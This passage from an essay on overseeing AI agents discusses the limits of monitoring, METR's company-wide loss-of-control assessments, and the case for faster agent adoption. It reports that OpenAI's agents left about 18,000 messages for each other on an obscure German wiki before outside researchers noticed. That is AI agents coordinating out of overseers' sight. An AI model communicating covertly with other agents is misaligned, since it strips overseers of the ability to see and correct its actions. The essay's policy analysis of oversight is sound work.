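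Monitoring comes too late for irreversible harm, and it fails if nobody is looking in the right place. Muncaster reports that OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages for each other on a little-known German wiki before outside researchers worked out what was happening. OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour.

Outside reviewers can look inside companies as well. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control for each company as a whole instead of model by model. Such a review can cover unreleased models and the freedom that staff give them. METR's work at Anthropic shows the weakness of voluntary access, since the company chose what the public could read. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let legislators see the evidence without revealing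 it to competitors.

The stored-risk argument can also justify faster adoption, so that society encounters each generation of agents while the agents' mistakes are still small. OpenAI and Anthropic both favour more delegation and earn more from it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The main weakness of the case for faster adoption is that lessons from today's agents may not apply to later ones. A company that learns to catch one model's clumsy errors may be no better at catching the next model's subtle ones, and by then it may have dismissed the staff who could do the work themselves. Faster adoption would also narrow the gap only if it outpaced growth in capability. The case is strongest where mistakes are reversible and delay is itself harmful, as when security teams use agents to find and repair flaws that attackers' agents are already looking for. It is much weaker for hospitals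 and power grids, where even small, instructive accidents can injure people.
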